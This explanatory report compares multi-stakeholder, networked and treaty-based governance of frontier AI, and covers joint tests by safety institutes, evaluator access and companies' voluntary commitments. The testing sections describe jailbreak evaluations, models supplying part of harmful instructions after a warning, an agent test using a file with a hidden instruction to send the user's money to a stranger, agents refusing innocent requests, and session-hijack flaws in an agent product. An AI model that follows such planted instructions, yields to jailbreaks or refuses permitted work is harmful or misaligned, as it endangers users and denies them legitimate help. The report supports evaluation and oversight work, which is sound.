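# Governing AI through multi-stakeholder networks or through treaties

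## What do multi-stakeholder, networked and treaty-based governance mean?

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means making and applying rules for AI that reach beyond a single country. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people nearly everywhere use them and could be harmed by their misuse. A government that legislates only for its own territory therefore cannot address all of the risk.

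In multi-stakeholder networks, companies, government testing bodies, outside evaluators, scientists and civil society groups agree on commitments, tests and standards. In treaty-based governance, states negotiate agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. The first approach is often described as voluntary and flexible, and the second as binding and slow. These descriptions are often accurate, but there are exceptions. A treaty may impose few obligations on its members, and a rule that companies helped to write may become enforceable in court as part of a contract.

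### Multi-stakeholder governance

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments are one participant among several, alongside companies, civil society and experts. Its best-known official statement dates from 2005 and concerns the internet, but the term is older. *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), an Internet Governance Project keynote speech on the term's history, traces it to United Nations (UN) summits of the 1990s, which had begun to admit civil society groups. The engineers and organisations that ran the internet adopted it only between 2002 and 2005, during a dispute with governments.

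The dispute arose at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many states objected that ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, was in effect making world policy under a contract with the US government. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) with 40 members from governments, the private sector and civil society. WGIG's 2005 report defined internet governance as all three groups, "in their respective roles", developing and applying shared norms, rules and procedures for the internet.

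The phrase about roles was a compromise. In the WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments adopted the definition and, in the next paragraph, declared that policy authority over the internet is "the sovereign right of States". Either side can cite the agenda, in which governments asked for management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic" and, eight paragraphs later, for a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels".

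The Internet Governance Project objects to this vagueness. Any organisation can claim the label by inviting many people to a meeting, whether it merely consults them or shares the decision with them. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, set a stricter test. At least two classes of actor, out of states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, must work together on an issue that they regard as public. Several of the participants must also hold authority under procedural rules, an arrangement that Raymond and DeNardis call polyarchy. If one participant commands and the rest obey, the rest have no real part in governing.

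Four classes of actor give eleven possible combinations of two or more. Authority can be spread in two ways, with similar formal powers for everyone or different powers for different participants, which makes 22 forms. The cases that the test excludes matter more than the number of forms. A ministry that consults companies and then decides alone does not pass. An industry association does not pass either, because it contains only firms. Nor does a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the company alone can write and rewrite that policy, it is self-regulation, however many experts the company has consulted.

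### Multilateral governance and the life of a treaty

In multilateral governance, only states make decisions, even if they consult others. Scholte (2020), in *Multistakeholderism*, describes multi-stakeholder governance as a major alternative to multilateral governance and sometimes a challenge to it. Multilateral governance works mainly through treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make and leave treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". So conventions, protocols and charters can all be treaties.

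Negotiation ends with adoption, the act that fixes the text. Normally every state that took part in drafting must agree. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

Next, states sign the treaty, often subject to ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs on these terms shows that it is willing to continue the treaty-making process, but does not yet consent to be bound by the treaty. It must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

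A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, its government has time to get any approval it needs at home, often a vote in parliament, and to enact legislation. When it signs or ratifies, a state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for itself. It may not do so if the treaty forbids it or if the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

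A treaty may not be in force even after states have ratified it. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that certain states be among them. If the treaty sets no such condition, every negotiating state must consent. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

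Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. It creates no obligations for other states unless they consent. A state can therefore free-ride by staying out, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself.

Domestic implementation then turns the states' promises to each other into duties for people and firms. An AI company is not a party to the treaty, so its duties usually come from a national law, licence or regulator, although courts in some legal systems can apply certain treaty provisions directly. A state that fails to pass the necessary law cannot use its own legal system as an excuse to the other parties.

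States can also leave. Most withdrawals follow a clause in the treaty. Without one, the United Nations convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. If a party stays in but commits a serious breach, the remedies mostly release the other parties from their obligations. The others may agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it towards the offender. Any of the others may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. The convention provides no general power to fine the offender. Negotiators who want penalties or inspections have to write them into the particular treaty.

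Lawyers use "hard law" for binding rules and "soft law" for declarations, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. According to the United Nations guide, the parties' intention can be hard to establish. Soft law can also become binding over time. Provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not originally binding, may since have become binding as custom.

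### Networks, polycentric governance and regime complexes

Networked governance falls between a single treaty and a round table of stakeholders. Linked bodies, such as regulators, institutes and firms, coordinate with no single authority above them. In the classic account, *A New World Order*, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004) argues that states act as single units through their foreign ministries, but their parts also deal directly with their counterparts abroad. For example, securities regulators meet in an international organisation founded in 1984, environmental agencies train one another's inspectors, and judges read and cite foreign judgments.

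These officials exchange information, build records of good practice and help less experienced members. Because they meet repeatedly, they have reputations to protect. The network has no central power to coerce them, so each official must use their own authority at home to carry out what it has agreed. Slaughter nevertheless credits such networks with bringing national rules closer together and improving compliance with international agreements.

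Slaughter limits her networks to public officials as a safeguard. She contrasts them with looser "global policy networks" of public and private actors, in which nobody can tell who is exercising power for whom. Officials in a democracy answer to broad constituencies, whereas companies may act for profit and campaigners out of passion. Corporate involvement risks regulatory capture, in which an industry in practice controls the rules meant to govern it. In AI, a group of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods, closely fits Slaughter's description. Once companies join as decision-makers, the network also becomes multi-stakeholder.

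Polycentric governance is a broader idea, which many readers know from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren first formulated it in 1961, when they wrote about metropolitan areas governed by "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of one another", a phrase Raymond and DeNardis quote. Whether those centres work as a system or act separately has to be determined case by case. Polycentric governance can involve only one kind of actor, as in a diplomatic arrangement among states or an association of firms.

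A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue without a hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, used the term for the rules on plant genetic material and stressed the legal inconsistencies that result when negotiators in different forums rarely coordinate. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes on a scale between a comprehensive regime with a single hierarchy of rules and a scatter of institutions with few or no links. Climate policy is a regime complex in which a UN convention, clubs of large economies, bilateral deals, World Bank funds and a separate ozone treaty all affect emissions.

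The terms "networked", "polycentric" and "regime complex" describe how institutions connect. They don't specify who belongs to each institution or whether its rules are law, so a regime complex can include treaties.

### Who decides, does the rule bind, and who enforces it?

Arguments about the two approaches often conflate three questions: who decides on the rule, whether it is legally binding, and who enforces it. The answer to one does not determine the others. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was a treaty agreed by states, so it was both multilateral and hard law. But it placed no emission obligations on developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and Keohane and Victor judged its practical effect to be narrow and "ultimately symbolic". By contrast, governments only advise ICANN on domain names, yet it exercises its authority through private contracts.

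The same separation appears when each form of governance is applied to a single AI duty. Suppose a developer must test a frontier model before release to see whether it would give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and must withhold the model if the result exceeds a set threshold.

In a multi-stakeholder version, companies, biologists, civil society groups and officials agree on the test and the threshold together. Each company then writes the promise into its frontier safety framework and may hire an outside organisation, known as an independent evaluator, to run the test. In a networked version, safety institutes in several countries try the same test on the same model, compare their results and agree on a method. No institute can order another to use the method, and each country's own law determines whether a developer must submit to it.

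A treaty version takes longer to set up. Negotiators have to define "frontier model" and "release" precisely enough for national legislators to apply them. States then sign and ratify the treaty, and once it enters into force, each party requires the developers under its jurisdiction to test their models. The parties also need a means of verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. A developer in a country outside the treaty could still release an untested model without breaking it.

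If all of these arrangements operated at once, they would form a regime complex, in which several independent bodies each decide parts of the same duty. If the treaty and the companies' standard set different thresholds, no authority over both would exist to reconcile them, although a developer subject to a national law would have to obey that law.

| Version of the testing duty | Who decides | Does it bind in law? | Who enforces it? |
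|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge by companies, experts, civil society and officials | The participants together | No | No one formally; critics and customers can apply pressure |
| The same test as a condition in cloud-computing contracts | The participants write the test; the contracting firms adopt it | Yes, between those firms | The firms themselves, and courts if they sue |
| Common method from a network of safety institutes | Public officials | Not by itself | National regulators, where national law gives them the power |
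| Treaty without inspections or penalties | States | Yes, for states that join | Other parties, by protest or suspension |
| Treaty with inspections and national laws | States | Yes, for states, and for developers through national law | Inspectors report; national regulators and courts impose penalties |

The contract could constrain a developer that rents its computing power more tightly than the treaty without inspections would, because the cloud provider could cut off the developer's access. But the contract would not cover a company with its own data centres, and the developer and the provider could agree to drop the clause. Legal force, coverage and strictness vary separately, so a proposal for AI has to specify all three.

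### Compliance, behavioural effect and impact

A rule's success can be judged by compliance, behavioural effect or impact. Compliance means that those subject to the rule did what it required. Behavioural effect is the difference between what they did and what they would have done without the rule. Impact is the resulting reduction in the problem, which here is the danger of a biological attack with an AI model's help.

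Full compliance with a pledge does not always mean that the pledge changed behaviour. In an invented example, five companies pledge to run the biological test before every release. Over the next year they release 20 models and test all 20, so compliance is 100%. But all five already had a policy of testing every model and would have tested the same 20 without the pledge, so its behavioural effect is zero. The pledge therefore cannot have made anyone safer through the companies' testing.

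Now suppose that the companies would have tested only 4 of the 20 models without the pledge, and that they test 14 with it. Compliance falls to 70%, and the companies have broken their word on six releases, but the pledge has still produced ten additional tests. Those tests may have no impact if they miss the dangerous knowledge, if the companies release the models regardless of the results, or if a sixth company that never signed releases an equally capable model untested.

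A binding law, like a pledge, can fail to change behaviour much. Several north-eastern US states set a legal limit on emissions and auctioned permits under it, but Keohane and Victor observed in 2010 that the permits sold for so little that they were unlikely to have much effect on behaviour. A treaty can also have effects beyond its main purpose. Some studies they cite found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had done far more to limit warming gases than Kyoto had.

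Compliance is usually the easiest of these to measure, because it takes only the text of the rule and a record of conduct. Measuring behavioural effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Comparing companies or states that signed with those that did not can exaggerate the effect, since those most willing to comply tend to sign first. Impact is even harder to establish when a rule is meant to prevent rare disasters. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence that a testing rule works if an attack was unlikely anyway.

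## How do safety institutes, evaluators and scientists work together across borders?

Ten government testing bodies founded the main network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Chinese body belongs to the network, although China is home to several frontier developers. The group is a network of public officials in Slaughter's sense.

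The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In each area, the members say only what they "plan" to do, often "as appropriate". They accepted no duty to test a model, share a result or adopt a common method, so the statement contains little that a member could break. The network has no legal power over its members or over companies.

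In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, pointed out that the new name omits "safety". The British and American members had already dropped the word from their own names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

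American aims had shifted too. The founders had written of minimising harm, whereas NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote of practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's practical work changed less than its name, since its joint tests had been about measurement methods from the start.

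### The three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |
| Other members | Gave input; the report does not name them | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya; the US did not take part |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, all anonymous |
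| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same primary-school maths problems, after showing it eight worked examples. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, found that the results differed because of how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it allowed the model to write. After they fixed the code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

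A second gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake. On a reading test, the American team let the model reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. A common threshold is of little use without a common method, because the same model would have exceeded a limit of 80 in one country and stayed below it in the other two.

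The February 2025 exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English results, and that protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Telugu and some other languages, models sometimes opened with a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

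Another model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The testers could not have noticed these differences without speakers of those languages. But most languages had few reviewers, and the reported results come from a single run. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) also warns against reading the results as a judgement on whether any system was fit for release.

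The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% for AI agents in English. Even in the most favourable combinations of model and risk, the rate reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. This comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and topics. Not every failure was dangerous, since an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, could not operate its tools. The two models used as judges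 disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages they were more lenient than the humans, so a tester who relied on them alone would probably have overrated the agents' safety.

In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two further models on standard security puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, affected 13–40% of failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

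The two official accounts of this strand contradict each other on one finding. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Model E" got worse as the testers made its output more random, while "Model F" did not. In the UK institute's summary, Model F got worse and Model E did not. Outsiders cannot rerun the test to check which account is right because the members withheld the models' names.

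The United States was absent from this third exercise, but the testers used a version of one hacking benchmark that CAISI had built. The participants did not share the work evenly. Adan and colleagues coded every member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, which Singapore ran on its own platform. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, has any documented model runs, so money alone does not explain the division. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025.

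### What the members agreed in 2026, and what they left open

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, describe their methods so others can repeat them, and match the set-up to the purpose, which may mean drawing out a model's best performance. They should check their results for faults, even on a small budget, and report each test separately. They should also make headline findings clear to non-specialists, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and account for different languages and cultures in their tests.

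Five questions stayed open:

- whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm;
- what to test first when money and staff are short;
- which details to publish and which to withhold;
- how flexible a standard report should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

The agreed points concern how to run and report a test. None sets a result at which a developer should hold a model back.

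The network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July under the group's new initials. It covers tests that software can grade, mostly existing ones. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do, such as the biological weapons test described earlier. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the founders named that in 2024 as a subject for shared approaches.

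Individual members of the network have addressed several of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, France's about priorities and Canada's about disclosure. These are the institutes' own views, not the network's positions. The network plans to work on guidance about agents next.

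### Who gets to test a model before release

The joint tests mainly used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so the testers rarely needed a developer's permission. They need permission to test an unreleased model, unless a national law gives them a right of access. Each institute negotiates access with each company separately, and the network as a whole has no access agreement.

The US body announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that these agreements allow testing before and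 after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Such versions let testers check whether a model can answer questions, such as those about pathogens, that its safeguards would otherwise make it refuse.

Two institutes can also test one model together. In 2024 the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had a "limited period of pre-deployment access", according to their summary, which is reproduced on Longterm Wiki. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the model came out and published an overview afterwards.

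This kind of cooperation depends on governments as well as companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to the British testers. The UK was the network's coordinator at the time, but the network has no procedure for insisting on access.

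American testing has become harder for outsiders to see. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff of the US centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Foreign institutes that rely on the centre's findings have to consider whether political staff could influence those findings.

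Independent evaluators have even less bargaining power. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while independent evaluators depend on grants, contracts and free access or computing credits from the developers they assess. Adan and colleagues examined general research-access programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. None offered long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher who expects to reapply has a reason to avoid embarrassing the provider, even if no contract forbids it.

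Access before release usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check the report for secrets, because METR had received sensitive internal information for the assessment. But readers cannot tell from the report whether OpenAI had anything else removed.

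Some secrecy also protects the public. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators share information by default but withhold instructions for weapons, working jailbreaks, and test questions that developers could use in training. Developers and trusted governments could see more than the public. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer so that readers can judge possible bias.

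More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed a letter asking for stricter terms in September 2026, after several company leaders had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also says companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations or have other significant business with them. These are the signatories' requests and do not describe what companies now offer.

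### What companies tell one another

Developers tend to see outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, takes this view and says the right mix of the two depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and how much expertise the developer already has. This approach would largely leave developers to decide when they need outside testing.

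Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The agreement covers flaws that could undermine a model's safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company discovers a new kind of jailbreak, it can warn the others before attackers use it against them.

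A warning of this kind could work faster than any diplomatic channel. But the firms share the information in confidence, so outsiders cannot count the warnings or find out whether they led to fixes. Developers outside the forum have no duty to take part. The forum is also not a multi-stakeholder body, because only companies belong to it.

### Two scientific reports

Governments also need a shared account of the evidence, and two scientific bodies now provide one. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. An advisory panel with members from some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and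 Development comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. They focus on general-purpose AI and its risks and do not recommend policies.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to cover the opportunities and effects of AI as well as its risks. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the panel's purpose as giving governments a common evidence base.

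The American objection was that the UN had exceeded its mandate. A separate critique in Tech Policy Press, which Stokel-Walker links to, argues that the panel's preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. This concern has some force because a political body voted on the members, and people serving in a personal capacity can still have ties to a government or an employer.

Governments also have influence over the older report. They commissioned it and chose most of its advisory panel, and the UK institute has hosted its secretariat. Its writers' control over the text is a safeguard, but it depends on the goodwill of the sponsoring states. The UN panel can claim a mandate from nearly every country, including many that have no safety institute. Those governments may find it harder to dismiss its findings as the view of a few rich states.

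### Has any of this changed a release or a rule?

A test can change a release only if the tester gets the model in time, finds a problem and tells the developer, and the developer acts on it. In the first two joint exercises, the models were already public, so the tests could not affect the decision to release them. The British and American institutes reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but Anthropic released it, and no public evidence shows what the company would have done without their findings.

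There is better evidence of repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, a government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's work changed what the company did, since OpenAI had apparently not found the flaws itself. But the product was already on sale, and CAISI found the flaws through a bilateral arrangement with OpenAI, not through the network.

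On rules, the members have so far influenced the network more than it has influenced them. The network's July 2026 guidance builds on a draft by NIST. In February, NIST had observed that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The guidance also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which had set requirements for valid and reproducible tests a year earlier. There is no public sign yet of a law based on the network's documents, though regulators have had only a few months to use the most detailed one.

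The influence of the scientific reports is harder to assess, because ministers who read them have usually read much else. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that the UN was unlikely to change anything materially in the short run. The first chance to review the panel's powers comes in 2027 or 2028.

The changes the institutes made to their own methods are easier to document. After their scores differed in November 2024, they agreed on prompts and software before the next hacking test began, which shortened the review. A single automatic judge proved unreliable in February 2025, so they used two in July and asked human reviewers to record more about each answer.

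## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Company executives usually decide whether to release a frontier model. Since 2023, governments have tried to influence those decisions by asking companies for public promises. Researchers have examined the earliest set most closely, and found evidence in the companies' own documents that they had kept about half of those promises on average, with wide differences between firms. Later promises are harder to check because many are vague. Four leading companies have loosened the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

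### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangers, including help with weapons and hacking ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
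- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that anyone who copies them can use to run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish their models' capabilities and limits;
- study risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the commitments changed between the first two signings. The July text covered only models more powerful than any yet released, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that lagged behind its rivals could release its strongest model yet without the pledge applying to it. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues took effect,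 and they outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

In October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. It covers many of the same topics, including testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies that take part answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD does not audit the answers, so readers can compare them but cannot tell whether they are true.

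The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at an AI summit in South Korea and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai.

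| Round | Companies | Central promise | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight commitments on safety, security and trust | No one |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Open to any developer | Eleven actions | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below its thresholds | No one formally; outsiders can read the frameworks |
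| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | Auditors whom the companies hire |

### How much of the 2023 pledge can outsiders confirm?

The White House set up no monitoring, so Wang and colleagues did their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only material that the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024.

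One of the three indicators on model weights is whether a company has an insider threat detection programme, a way to notice an employee trying to steal a model. To score it, the researchers read the company's main documents, including its technical reports, product policies and safety framework. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it linked to. The company scored 1 if the documents were sufficient to show such a programme, and 0 if they were insufficient or none were found. When scorers disagreed about an indicator, the team wrote more specific criteria for it.

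The other two indicators on weights concern cybersecurity and limits on which staff have access, so a company that passed only the insider-threat indicator would score 33% on this commitment.

A company may have scored zero because it has no programme, because the researchers missed the page describing its programme, or because it keeps its programme secret. Secrecy is plausible here, since a published account of how a company watches its staff could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment shows that the researchers found no public proof and doesn't establish that the company broke its promise.

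OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. At least one company scored 100% on six of the eight commitments, so it was possible to carry out and document most of the pledge. Companies did worst by far on securing model weights, averaging 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

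Some of those zeros matter more than others. Wang and colleagues note that the White House gave the same text to companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, was releasing the weights of its main models at the time, though it may still have had unreleased ones to protect.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher. Neither pattern shows that joining the forum or signing early improved a company's conduct. The forum's members are among the largest developers and can afford staff to write detailed reports, which raise their scores because the scoring is based on published documents.

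The scores also depend on how strictly the researchers read each promise. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. One scorer might accept a blog post that describes such a team, while another might want evidence that the team has stopped a product. Each indicator also has only two possible marks, so a company that barely passes gets the same score as one that does far more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loses detail but argue that narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for subjective judgement.

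A company can also publish good documents and still act badly. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI, the top scorer, had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper relied on company emails. A study that looked only at what companies publish about themselves would have missed such evidence.

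Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment and fit the signatory's place in the industry. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing. The report could explain what they have done and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

### What do the safety frameworks commit companies to?

The simplest Seoul promise was to publish a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so, while the pledge had twenty signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the summit, so the pledge can explain at most ten of the twelve. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

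Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, then assessed the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

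Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The SaferAI team compared the text of the promises with an outside ideal that the companies had never agreed to meet, whereas Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises. The SaferAI scores are therefore not compliance rates. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still score 10% because it had promised so little, or score well and break its promises.

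The researchers also calculated how a hypothetical company would score if it matched the highest mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
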